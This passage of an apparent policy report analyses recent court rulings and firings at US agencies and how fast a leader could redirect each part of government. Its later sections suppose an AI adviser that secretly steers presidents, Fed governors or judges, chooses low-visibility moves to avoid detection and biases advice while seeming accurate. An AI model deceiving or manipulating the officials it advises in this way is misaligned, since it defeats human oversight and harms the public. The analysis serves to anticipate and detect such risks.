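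In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. The president can't do this alone, Roberts reasoned, so he depends on subordinates and must be able to dismiss them if he is to answer for what they do. Roberts also argued that the commission clearly executes the law, since it makes binding rules under about 80 statutes, punishes companies that break them and sues on behalf of the United States. For historical support, he relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which he read as recognizing the president's power to dismiss officers at will, and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision about a dismissed postmaster.

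Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the 1935 rule when it built its agencies. Roberts replied that this reliance was the problem, because shielding an agency from the president does not shield it from politics and often makes it more obedient to Congress. Carpenter's history of the Interstate Commerce Commission supports him on this point.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She found no evidence that the people who wrote and ratified the Constitution had adopted a general rule that the president could dismiss officials at will. In her reading, the House in 1789 discussed whether the president could remove officials at all, not whether Congress could limit that power. She also pointed to early bodies that were at least partly independent, including one that ran the mint, though Roberts answered that the president could dismiss their members.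 She argued that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The commission's protection had strong conservative support as recently as 1988. That year, according to *A President Unbound*, an essay in the California Law Review, Chief Justice William Rehnquist quoted the 1935 decision with approval in a 7–1 ruling. In the passage he quoted, the Court had warned that a president who could dismiss commissioners at will would threaten the commission's independence.

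### Barrett's objection

Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, wrote that the two rulings are in "serious tension". According to *Slaughter*, any agency that applies a law to private parties exercises executive power and must be under the president's control. The Federal Reserve seems to fit that description, since it supervises banks and enforces rules against them. Yet in *Cook* the Court made an exception for it, based on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which managed the early republic's currency without being fully under presidential control. Barrett asked how history can "support both a categorical rule and a carveout".

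She raised two further questions that the Court did not answer. The first is why an exception based on monetary policy also covers the Federal Reserve's regulatory work. The majority suggested only that Congress might not be able to add new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy. The second is whether other agencies could claim a similar exception. *Slaughter* leaves open the position of certain specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, and the Congressional Research Service expects future cases to depend on whether a body resembles something from the founding era.

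Barrett's objection is logically persuasive. The likely consequences of political control over the currency seem to have influenced the majority's result at least as much as the early banks did. Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, wrote that he saw no good reason to unsettle the Federal Reserve's position. The Trump administration had not asked the Court to do so either. It accepted for the purposes of the case that a president cannot dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors over policy, though it claimed that power over the Federal Trade Commission.

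### The labor statistics commissioner

The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures on jobs and inflation, has a four-year term, but the president can fire them without cause. The survey answers that Devins and Lewis analyzed suggest that presidents had mostly left the bureau alone.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. Statisticians and economists protested, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term. Stocks fell that day, but the weak jobs figures and new tariffs were enough to explain the fall,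 so it is weak evidence of how investors viewed the dismissal.

Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticized the bureau. Economists of both parties questioned his qualifications, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

The bureau continued to publish figures that were unfavorable to the president. The next monthly report showed only 22,000 new jobs, and a few days later the bureau estimated that it had overstated employment growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000. Its procedures probably helped protect the figures from interference. Career staff compile the estimates from surveys of employers and households, and the commissioner sees the results only when they are finished. Changing them would require the cooperation of many statisticians or an open change of method. Outside economists also compare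 the figures with private payroll data and tax records, so a crude falsification would be hard to hide. A leader could do more damage by cutting the surveys' budget until the figures became unreliable.

### The CDC and its vaccine advisers

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relies on its scientific standing for influence over medicine, and the law does little to protect its leaders. The president needs the Senate's consent to appoint its director but can dismiss the director at will. Outside experts on its vaccine committee advise on who should receive which vaccine. They have fixed terms, but the health secretary appoints them and can remove them.

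On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticized vaccines or pandemic policy. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as CDC director on July 29, and the White House dismissed her on August 27. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had ordered her to approve the new advisers' recommendations in advance and to dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy disputed her account. Several of the agency's most senior scientists resigned in protest, and Kennedy's deputy took over as acting director. Brown (2026) reported in *Trump Celebrates One Black Woman's Historic Rise While Renewing Push to Oust* that Erica Schwartz was appointed permanent director in August 2026.

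National policy changed within months. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. In January 2026 the CDC began recommending vaccines against 11 diseases for every child, down from 17.

These recommendations matter because other rules refer to them. Federal law requires most insurers to pay for the vaccines the committee recommends, and many states use its advice to decide which vaccines pharmacists can give. Opponents of the changes could therefore limit their effects by removing those references from the rules.

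- California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice, and a group of northeastern states did much the same. Some states also changed their rules so that pharmacists could follow medical societies instead of the CDC.
- The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood schedule, and with other medical societies it sued Kennedy over his changes.
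- AHIP, the main association of health insurers, announced in September 2025 that its members would keep covering all the vaccines recommended at the start of that month, until the end of 2026.

These measures did not return the dismissed advisers to the committee, but many patients kept access to vaccines they might otherwise have lost. The protection depended on where people lived. Florida's leaders, for example, responded by proposing to end all of the state's vaccine requirements. Insurers had a financial reason to help, because vaccines usually cost less than treating the diseases they prevent, but their promise has an end date.

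The response may also hurt the CDC. Now that states and medical societies have built alternatives, a future president who wanted to weaken the agency could point out that the country had managed without its advice.

### Job protection for career officials

Presidents can dismiss political appointees at will, but most career officials can lose their jobs only for misconduct or poor performance, and can appeal. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a plan from his first term to remove these protections from officials whose work influences policy. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service, published the final rule in February 2026. It estimated that the rule would affect about 50,000 positions, roughly 2 percent of the workforce. Unions of federal employees sued.

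The administration argues that officials who shape policy should answer to the elected president, and that existing procedures make it too hard to dismiss those who perform badly or obstruct. The rule forbids dismissals based on party loyalty, but an official who has lost the right to appeal would find it hard to prove such a motive. The rule does not dismiss anyone by itself. The president decides by separate order which positions it covers.

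Its main effect could come from officials anticipating dismissal. An official who could be dismissed for unwelcome advice has a reason to stop giving it, and in Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learn less when they doubt they will keep their jobs. Career officials outside the new category are also less secure, because they appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now replace.

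### What stopped leaders and what did not

The table compares the attempts to remove officials. It leaves out the career officials' rule, which works more gradually.

| Body | Protection | Time to remove the officials | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's central bank | Fixed term, weakened by decree in 2018 | Same day | Interest rate fell from 24 to 8.25 percent in ten months |
| Federal Reserve | 14-year term and for-cause protection | Cook still in office after 15 months | Rates rose against the president's wishes |
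| Federal Trade Commission | Seven-year term and for-cause protection | At once, apart from a court-ordered return | Democrats lost their seats |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four-year term only | Same day | No visible change in the figures |
| CDC director | Senate confirmation only | Same day, 29 days after confirmation | An acting director close to Kennedy took over |
| Vaccine advisers | Fixed terms set by the health secretary | Same day | Fewer vaccines recommended for all children |

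The law made the clearest difference, but only where judges enforced it before the official left office. Cook and Slaughter both had for-cause protection in statute, and lower courts sided with both. The Supreme Court let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit but kept Slaughter out during hers. If the Court had treated Cook the same way, Trump could have tried to fill her seat in the autumn of 2025. The Federal Reserve's legal protection also depended on one vote in a 5–4 ruling.

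The Federal Reserve's importance seems to have influenced that vote. The majority emphasized that even a suspicion of political control can damage a currency, and the government chose not to challenge the governors' protection directly. Reputation and the fear of a visible failure therefore probably strengthened the governors' legal protection, though they did not deter Trump from trying to dismiss Cook. It is hard to say how much the law, reputation and fear of failure each contributed, because all three protected the same institution.

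Professional standing did not prevent any of the dismissals. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by a large bipartisan majority, and the vaccine committee had guided American doctors for decades, yet McEntarfer and the committee's members were all removed in a day. As at the FDA, outside groups had more success after the dismissals, by opposing a replacement or limiting the effects of a new policy. Opposition to Antoni helped because the president needed the Senate's consent to appoint him, but Kennedy could choose new vaccine advisers without anyone's consent, so the medical societies could only work around them.

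How an organization does its work also affected how easily a leader could take control of it. The labor statistics commissioner cannot easily change a jobs figure, whereas a new vaccine committee can change its advice with one vote. The Federal Reserve's chair has one vote in twelve. In Turkey, a committee offered little protection because the president could dismiss the central bank's governor, its deputy governors and the members of its rate-setting committee.

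Turkey is the best evidence on whether failure restrains a leader. Investors reacted within hours of Ağbal's dismissal, and ordinary people saw prices rise every week, but the policy of low rates lasted another two years. Visible failure made the policy harder to maintain, but Erdoğan apparently believed in his theory, and he could partly shield supporters from its effects with higher minimum wages and a scheme that compensated savers for the falling lira. The possible failures were less visible in the United States. A child who misses a vaccine may not fall ill for years, if at all, so the health secretary faced no equivalent of a currency crash.

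These comparisons involve few cases, most of them from one administration. The bodies also differ in their work, their staff and how much the leader cared about them. Trump kept trying for more than a year to get lower interest rates, so indifference cannot explain why the Federal Reserve successfully resisted him. It is less clear how hard he would have tried to change the jobs figures.

### The democratic case for control

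Roberts gives the standard argument for presidential control in *Slaughter*. If one elected person is responsible for executing the laws, voters know whom to thank or blame, and can remove that person at the next election. They cannot vote out a commissioner with a seven-year term. The commissioners Trump dismissed had been chosen under his predecessor, and he had just won an election by promising different policies. On this view, an agency that continues its old policies after such an election is overruling the voters.

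One answer is that voters also elect Congress, which created these protections by passing laws that presidents signed. If voters dislike an independent commission, their representatives can abolish it or change its terms. This is a good answer on democratic grounds, but it does not address Roberts's constitutional claim that Congress lacks the power to make such an arrangement.

The stronger case for insulation is that elections are poor at correcting some kinds of mistakes. Turkish voters re-elected Erdoğan in May 2023, when official inflation was about 40 percent. They may have blamed others for it or preferred him for other reasons, as they were entitled to do, but because they were voting on everything at once, they could not use the election to tell him to raise interest rates. In *Cook*, Roberts himself quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning about "the temptations of momentary exigencies"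 in managing money. He evidently thinks that independence should take priority over accountability to voters in at least this area.

The argument for insulation is even stronger for official statistics, because voters need accurate figures to judge a president's record. A president who controlled the figures would be less accountable, so independence here serves accountability, the purpose Roberts assigns to presidential control. In his *Slaughter* opinion, Roberts distinguishes the power to enforce laws from gathering information to help Congress, and says that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Congress could perhaps protect a statistics office on that basis, although nobody has tested this in court.

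Vaccine advice and antitrust enforcement are harder cases. Experts can estimate how many infections a vaccine prevents, but deciding whether to recommend it for every child also involves judgments about risk, cost and parents' choices, and an elected government has a legitimate say in those. Voters can also reasonably disagree about how strictly to treat large companies. But a president with full control of the Federal Trade Commission could use its investigations against companies that oppose him and spare those that support him. For-cause protection hindered such abuse, but it also hindered new presidents who wanted to change enforcement policy for honest reasons.

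## How quickly a captured leader could redirect each part of government

A leader can often replace the head of a government body in a day, but changing its decisions may take weeks or years. After a change of leadership, Turkey's central bank cut interest rates in less than three weeks, while the CDC's vaccine committee took six months to drop a major recommendation. Under its new chair, the Federal Reserve raised rates instead of cutting them.

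How quickly a leader could redirect a part of government depends largely on how many people have to agree to a decision and how soon the leader can lawfully replace them. The estimates below assume a determined leader who obeys court orders. A leader who ignored the courts could move faster, but it would then be obvious that something was wrong.

### The Federal Reserve's staggered terms

The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, and according to the Federal Reserve, one term ends on January 31 of every even-numbered year. A president who takes office in January 2029 could therefore fill Christopher Waller's seat in 2030 and Michael Barr's in 2032. If re-elected, the same president could fill Michelle Bowman's seat in 2034 and Philip Jefferson's in 2036. The fourth appointment would complete a majority seven years after the president first took office, with just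 under a year left to serve.

Wilcox (2026), a former research director at the Federal Reserve, also concludes in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have “For Cause” Protection?* that a two-term president seems guaranteed to get a majority eventually, with about a year left to use it.

This count assumes that every governor stays until the end of the term, and few do. Barack Obama appointed five new governors to the board in his first term, and Trump and Joe Biden appointed four each in theirs. Biden had his four by September 2023, less than three years after taking office. A governor who replaces one who left early serves only the rest of that term, but this hardly matters to a president who wants a majority now. A president would therefore need seven years to appoint a majority if the sitting governors all served out their terms, but only about three if they left at the usual rate.

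### What four governors could do about interest rates

Four loyal governors would be a majority of the Federal Reserve's seven-member board, but they would still be three votes short of controlling interest rates. The committee that sets rates has twelve votes, so a majority is seven. The Federal Reserve's *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee* gives seven votes to the governors and five to presidents or first vice presidents of the regional reserve banks. The New York bank always has one of those five, and the other eleven banks share four, which they fill by annual elections. Replacing all seven governors as their terms end would take 13 years, longer than any president can serve.

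But four governors could try to change who represents the banks. The directors of each bank choose its president for a five-year term, but the board must approve the choice and can refuse without giving a reason. This method is slow because the next regular round of appointments is due around the end of 2030. In December 2025 the board unanimously reappointed every bank president who wanted another term.

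The faster method is dismissal. The Federal Reserve Act lets the board remove any officer or director of a regional bank if it gives "the cause of such removal" in writing. The board has never used this power against a bank president, so no court has decided what counts as a cause. Axios' *What's at stake in the battle for reserve bank power* (2025) describes a legal opinion that bank presidents have no for-cause protection and are under the board's full control. If that is right, the board could dismiss a president for favoring high interest rates, as long as it gave that reason in writing.

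Wilcox found evidence on both sides in the drafting history of the 1913 act. The original bill allowed dismissal only for "incompetency, dereliction of duty, fraud, or deceit", and the House added a right to a hearing and required the U.S. president's approval. The Senate removed all of this, apparently after long public discussion, which suggests that it wanted weaker protection. But it kept the word "cause", although the same act lets other employers in the system dismiss people "at pleasure". Wilcox thinks Congress may have deliberately left the bank presidents somewhere in between. Since *Trump v. Cook*, a dismissed bank president could also argue that a fixed term and a requirement of cause entitle them to notice and a hearing.

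Even a lawful dismissal would not immediately give the majority another vote. Each bank seat has an elected alternate, who would probably vote in the meantime, and the bank's directors would choose the new president. The board already appoints half of the directors who choose, and it could veto their choices until they proposed someone acceptable. Leaving the seats empty would not be enough, because the committee could split four to four if one bank representative still voted. If the courts allowed the dismissals, a united majority could probably take over the committee within months, though a lawsuit like Cook's could add a year or more.

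The majority would also have to be willing. In December 2025, all three of Trump's appointees on the board voted for the reappointments, including Stephen Miran, who wanted much lower rates. Wilcox reports that Waller has since left the strong impression that he would oppose dismissing a bank president over views on rates. A president therefore needs four governors who would break with the system's customs, which is harder than finding four who prefer lower rates.

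### How one dismissal or an opposing Senate changes the count

Trump appointed three of the current governors: Warsh, Bowman and Waller. Obama first put Powell on the board, and Biden appointed Cook, Barr and Jefferson. The table shows how the balance would change in different circumstances.

| Event | Trump's appointees | Other governors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 4 |
| Cook leaves and her seat stays empty | 3 | 3 |
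| Cook leaves and the Senate confirms a replacement | 4 | 3 |
| Powell's term ends in January 2028 and the Senate confirms a replacement | 4 | 3 |
| Powell's term ends, the Senate confirms nobody and he stays | 3 | 4 |
| Any two of the other four leave and their seats stay empty | 3 | 2 |

If the Senate confirmed a replacement, a single successful dismissal would therefore give Trump a majority at once instead of in 2028, but otherwise it would produce only a tie. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block any nominee they consider too close to the administration. Only one Democratic senator voted to confirm Warsh. Even if Trump dismissed Cook right after her hearing on December 14, the outgoing Senate would have less than three weeks to confirm a replacement.

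The law also favors sitting governors if the Senate refuses to act. According to the text published by the Federal Reserve, a governor whose term has ended stays until a successor takes office. Miran's term ended in January 2026, and he stayed until Warsh took the seat in May. Powell could also stay after his term ends in January 2028. A president can fill a vacancy temporarily during a Senate recess, but senators can block this by holding brief formal sessions to avoid a long recess.

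Irwin suggests that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may feel freer to leave early once they trust the Senate to block unsuitable replacements. But if two of them left and the Senate confirmed nobody, Trump's three appointees would be a majority of the remaining five, as the last row of the table shows. An opposing Senate can keep new allies off the board, but it can preserve the existing balance only if the other governors stay or the Senate accepts a compromise nominee.

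### Commissions and ordinary departments

A president can now take over most commissions in days, because *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the president dismiss opposing members of almost any commission, and the remaining members can usually act without waiting for the Senate to confirm replacements. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) notes that many commissions already operate with only one or two members, all from the same party. It also cites Justice Kagan's estimate that as many as 48 agencies had for-cause protection.

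A leader who controls a commission's votes can get it to drop a lawsuit in one meeting, but making a binding rule takes longer. The commission normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court will accept. The ruling may also make new rules harder to defend. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in *Slaughter* whether Congress would have given the commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Cleary Gottlieb expects companies to argue in court that a commission's powers cannot stand without the independence that came with them.

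An ordinary department has a single head, so a leader can redirect it without winning a board's votes. When a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, the president can usually name an acting head within days. That person may serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. The law that allows this does not cover seats on the Federal Reserve's board or most other multi-member bodies.

The new head can change some policies almost immediately, depending on their legal form. The FDA's guidance on flavored vapes appeared six days after Trump's lunch with tobacco executives, because the agency skipped the normal rulemaking process. The rule that weakened job protection for career officials took more than a year. Nobody at the top of the administration opposed it, so the process accounts for most of the delay.

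### Stopping and starting

Leaders can generally stop an agency's work much faster than they can make it do something new. Trump froze foreign aid on January 20, 2025. By March 10, his administration had canceled about 5,200 of the roughly 6,200 programs at the US Agency for International Development, which ran most of that aid. The agency closed on July 1, and the State Department took over its remaining programs.

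Canceling a program requires no knowledge of the subject. Someone has to stop the payments and send the staff home, and people who object can do little by refusing to cooperate. A new program needs money, legal authority and people who know how to run it. Federal contracts are also easier to end than to start. The government can normally end one for its own convenience, but a new one usually requires competitive bids, and a losing bidder's protest can delay the work for about 100 days.

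Courts add to this imbalance. A company can sue over a new rule, but since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law in a particular case. In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. Several resigned rather than ask the court to dismiss it, but the department had a signed request within four days, and a judge dismissed the case in April. In September a prosecutor three days into the job obtained an indictment of James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump wanted charged. A judge threw it out in November because the prosecutor had been appointed unlawfully.

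Some parts of government are exceptions because they already have trained people waiting for orders, or can train them quickly. An army spends most of its time preparing for possible tasks, so it can start one within days. Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion in July 2025. The agency shortened its training for officers and agents, and by January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security reported that the agency had hired more than 12,000 of them, more than doubling their number. It would be much harder to expand skilled work such as drug review or bank supervision that quickly.

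The power to stop government work may be enough for a captured leader. An adviser steering the leader toward less scrutiny of AI systems could recommend closing the offices that test these systems, or cutting their budgets, and present this as a way to save money. Neither step would require building a skilled new agency.

### Which bodies are fastest to redirect

The times below are rough estimates based on legal powers and recent cases. They apply to the United States.

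| Part of government | Time to stop or reverse existing work | Time to start substantial new work | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military operations | Hours or days | Days or weeks, if forces have trained for it | Refusal of clearly unlawful orders |
| Diplomacy | Days | Months, if other governments must agree | Foreign governments |
| Prosecution and immigration enforcement | Days | Days or months | Judges, juries and recruitment |
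| Ordinary departments | Days or weeks | A year or more | Rulemaking, money and skilled staff |
| Commissions without for-cause protection | Days or weeks | A year or more | Rulemaking and lawsuits |
| Federal Reserve interest rates | Three to seven years for a board majority, then a dispute over the regional banks | The same | Terms, the Senate and courts |
| Federal courts | Eight years or more | The same | Life tenure |
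| State governments | No direct command | No direct command | Separate elections and laws |

A captured leader could redirect the military, diplomacy and enforcement fastest, because officials there have to follow direct orders and the president's constitutional authority over them is strongest. The president can order a strike through the defense secretary and can order the use of nuclear weapons without any other official's consent. Officers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they normally presume that an order is lawful. Congress can object to a military operation, though usually after it has begun. The slow, expert agencies with the best claim to autonomy would do little to stop an adviser from steering the president into a single sudden, irreversible military act.

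In the departments and commissions, expertise protects against a captured leader more than legal independence does, but only where a new head needs the career staff to change the results. It protected the jobs figures but not the vaccine advice, which a new head could change without them.

A president can influence the courts and state governments but cannot command them. Recent presidents have typically appointed about 230 federal judges in a four-year term, a little over a quarter of those with life tenure. Once appointed, those judges no longer depend on the president, and many cases go to judges whom other presidents chose. The federal government cannot order state officials to run a federal program, although it can offer or withhold money, and it can sometimes take control of a state's National Guard. States also run elections and employ most of the country's police. But courts and states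 mostly limit what a president does inside their own areas, and they cannot, for example, make the Environmental Protection Agency inspect a factory.

### Britain as a comparison

A British prime minister with a loyal majority in Parliament can redirect most of the government faster than an American president can. The prime minister can merge or split departments without new legislation, as Rishi Sunak did in a single day in February 2023. Parliament can also change the law quickly. In a single Saturday sitting in April 2025, it passed an act giving ministers control over steelworks.

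The Bank of England is easier to redirect than the Federal Reserve. A committee of nine sets interest rates, and four of its members are outsiders whom the finance minister appoints for three years each. The government also chooses the governor and the three deputy governors when their longer terms end, and Parliament does not have to consent. A government could therefore usually choose a majority of the committee within four years without dismissing anyone. It might not need a majority, because the finance minister sets the inflation target that the committee must pursue. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can also direct monetary policy by an order that lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it.

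Britain can also correct a leader much faster than the United States can. Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, and her finance minister dismissed the Treasury's top career official within days. On September 23 he announced large tax cuts without the usual independent forecast. The pound and government bonds fell sharply, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market. Within four weeks, a new finance minister had reversed most of the plan and Truss's own party had forced her to announce her resignation. Removing an American president normally requires impeachment and then a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a president.

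A British prime minister's colleagues could act within days if they noticed that an AI system was steering the prime minister, but they would need a reason to look for it. Truss's plan failed in public within hours, whereas a harmful policy that markets and voters liked would have given her party no reason to remove her.

### When the leader is captured and nobody knows

An openly hostile leader gives people time to prepare. Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve led Powell to stay on the board after his term as chair, and they gave judges and senators reason to suspect the motives behind a dismissal. A captured leader might praise the central bank's independence, attack nobody and wait. Governors would then see no reason to stay longer than usual, and the leader would need about three years to gain a board majority instead of seven.

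The nominees could look respectable, because they would not need to know about any plan. An adviser would only need to pick people whose views made their later decisions predictable. Investors would probably not be alarmed, since Bolhuis and colleagues found that long-term inflation expectations did not change when a political appointee held conventional views.

Staggered terms rely on successive presidents wanting different things. If one president fills two seats badly, the next can offset them with better appointments. This safeguard fails if the same AI system advises several presidents in a row, because each would add to the same majority without knowing it. But companies replace their leading AI models often, so a ten-year plan would work only if later models had the same aims. Each extra year would also give researchers more time to discover those aims.

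Reasonable-looking orders would also weaken the protection agencies get from outside groups. In Carpenter's account, allies defended an agency when they could see what they were about to lose. Few outsiders could see that when the FDA lost its reviewers. An adviser that took this into account would leave the vaccine schedule and the abortion pill alone and recommend a hiring freeze instead. Officials might not resist either. They can refuse an unlawful order and warn against a foolish one, but most would carry out a lawful order that came with a sensible explanation, as they should in a democracy.

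Agencies would still limit such an adviser, because it could ask only for things that looked reasonable to the people carrying them out. That would prevent a good deal of harm, but a series of individually harmless decisions could still be dangerous, because different offices would handle them without seeing the whole. Bodies that see many agencies at once, such as auditors and congressional budget committees, would probably have the best chance of noticing the pattern. The president's own budget office sees the most, but it is also among the quickest to follow the president.

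### When the insulated body is captured

Independence has the opposite effect if an AI system steers the head of an insulated body and the elected leader is free of its influence. The leader may see that the body is making bad decisions but be unable to overrule it. After *Cook*, a president needs a substantial cause to remove a governor. A governor's reliance on bad advice might look like an ordinary policy disagreement, and the law protects governors from being removed over those. A governor who joined the board in 2026 could serve until 2040. Congress could change the law or impeach the governor, but either would require many legislators to agree that something was wrong.

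Suppose a leader who fully controls a body misdirects it if captured and otherwise corrects its mistakes. The chance of harm is then the chance that the leader is captured. If the body is fully insulated from the leader, the chance of harm is the chance that the body itself is captured. Insulation therefore helps only when the body is less likely to be captured than the leader.

A committee may be much harder to capture than a body with a single head. Suppose each member of a twelve-person committee has a 5 percent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that a majority, at least seven, are captured is about one in two million. But if all twelve rely on the same AI system for their forecasts, the chance could be 5 percent, the same as for one person. Staggered terms and separate appointments would make no difference, because every new member would start using the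 same system.

Appeals are a further safeguard for the courts, because they let one group of judges correct another without the president's help. They would correct fewer errors if judges at every level used the same AI system to research the law. The Federal Reserve's regional banks have their own research staff, which gives the bank presidents a source of advice outside Washington. That separation could protect the Fed's rate-setting committee against capture, but only if the banks' economists do not all depend on the same AI model.

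## Whether AI would weaken agencies' claim to expertise

Gifford Pinchot's bureau was powerful in 1905 partly because a politician who doubted it had few other foresters to ask. A president who doubts an agency today can ask an AI system instead and get a detailed answer in minutes. If that answer is as good as the agency's, the agency loses the uniqueness that Carpenter considers essential to stable autonomy.

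### What better advice does to deference

A leader defers to an agency when b² ≤ V + C, where b² is the leader's loss from the agency's different aims, V is the value of the agency's knowledge, and C is the political damage from overruling it. The fisheries bureau has b = 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.64, so while V was 1 it needed no allies to win deference.

Suppose an AI adviser can predict most of the variation in how well the fish breed, which cuts V to 0.25. The leader now overrules the bureau unless the political trouble from doing so would be at least 0.39. The bureau's knowledge and goals haven't changed, but it now needs a coalition to stay independent.

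The leader also has more reason to dismiss the staff. When V was 1, replacing the bureau's experts with loyal beginners would have raised the leader's loss from 0.64 to 1, even without protests. Beginners who use the AI adviser would reduce the loss to 0.25, so the leader gains by replacing the experts if protests add less than 0.39 to the loss. At the FDA, outside groups fought much less over departing reviewers than over particular drugs, so protests may often add less than that.

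With AI, complexity would also protect agencies less. In Callander's theory, a recommendation reveals only part of what an expert knows, so a leader who departs from it is partly guessing. But a health secretary who learns that reviewers would approve a drug at one dose could ask an AI system about every other dose.

All this assumes that the adviser is honest. Suppose it predicts the fish stock just as well but secretly steers policy so that the stock ends up, on average, 1.5 away from the leader's target. The leader's loss is 1.5² + 0.25, or 2.5, compared with 0.64 from deferring to the bureau and 1 from acting without advice. The leader still expects to lose only 0.25 and so sees no reason to go back to the bureau. Any hidden shift larger than about 0.62 leaves the leader worse off than deferring to the bureau would.

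Honest and accurate advice from AI weakens the bureau but leaves the leader better off. The danger is that the leader will trust the advice more than it deserves. Capable systems may be especially dangerous, because a leader who finds a system right about everything they can check will also trust it on things they can't.

A leader might notice the shift by looking at results. With V at 0.25, the fish stock should usually end up within about 0.5 of the target, so one miss of 1.5 would look odd and a second would look very suspicious. But many policies take a long time to show results. A child who misses a vaccine, for example, may not get sick until years later. And if the leader hears the results from the same adviser, or has closed the office that measured them, the shift could continue for years. Independent statistics therefore become more valuable when leaders rely on AI.

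### How far AI can do agency work

Nobody seems to have measured V for a real agency, but several recent tests compare AI systems with people on parts of the work.

Forecasting is the area where AI has come closest to replacing experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a statistical tie. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville 2026) reports that AI systems also became statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench.

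A leader can now get AI forecasts about as good as a professional team's on questions that public information can answer. But Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a leader who can't tell a good AI forecaster from a mediocre one could still do badly.

AI may also weaken central banks' claim to expertise in economic forecasting, one of their main skills. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, cites work from 2024 in which language models forecast inflation about as well as a well-known survey of professionals. Tests on past data may overstate the models' accuracy, because their training data may include information about the inflation they have to predict.

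AI does less well on work that requires judgment. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65 percent of the grading criteria in October 2026. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding. A drug reviewer who made the same kind of error would mistake a flaw in a trial for an effect of the drug.

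*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models in a November test, including those two, met the employee standard. Work that meets 65 percent of the criteria helps an expert more than it helps a president, because the expert can find and fix the faulty parts, while a president without experts doesn't know which parts are faulty.

The tests closest to regulation give mixed results. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff to write *FDARxBench*, a set of more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels, the long documents that reviewers compare when they assess a generic drug.

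When given a whole label, the best models correctly answered 56 percent of the simple factual questions and 47 percent of those that required combining two sections. When given only the relevant passages, they scored about 82 percent. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right passage. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2. Several later versions have surpassed it, so current models would probably do better.

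In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked three general AI assistants and five specialized ones 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Being specialized did not guarantee better answers. A leader with an ordinary AI subscription may therefore get advice about as good as an agency gets from its custom-built system.

Models are weaker at anticipating what the people affected by a rule will object to. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on American agencies' rules from the past decade and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched points people had made. Some of the rest may have been sound points nobody had raised, but it was generally vaguer, with fewer citations and no personal experience behind it.

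In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the newest models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He excludes physical work and dealing with other people, which make up much of what inspectors, negotiators and agency heads do.

### How agencies use AI

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites a study that found nearly half of major federal agencies had experimented with AI by 2020. Spangher and colleagues write that at least seven agencies now report using it to analyze public comments.

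The FDA is one of the best-documented cases. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language-model assistant that the agency said could summarize side-effect reports, compare drug labels and write code. By December more than 70 percent of staff were using it voluntarily, the FDA said, and the agency was adding AI agents for more complex work, including drug reviews and inspections. In April 2026 Health Secretary Kennedy told Congress that more than 90 percent of the agency's reviewers used AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

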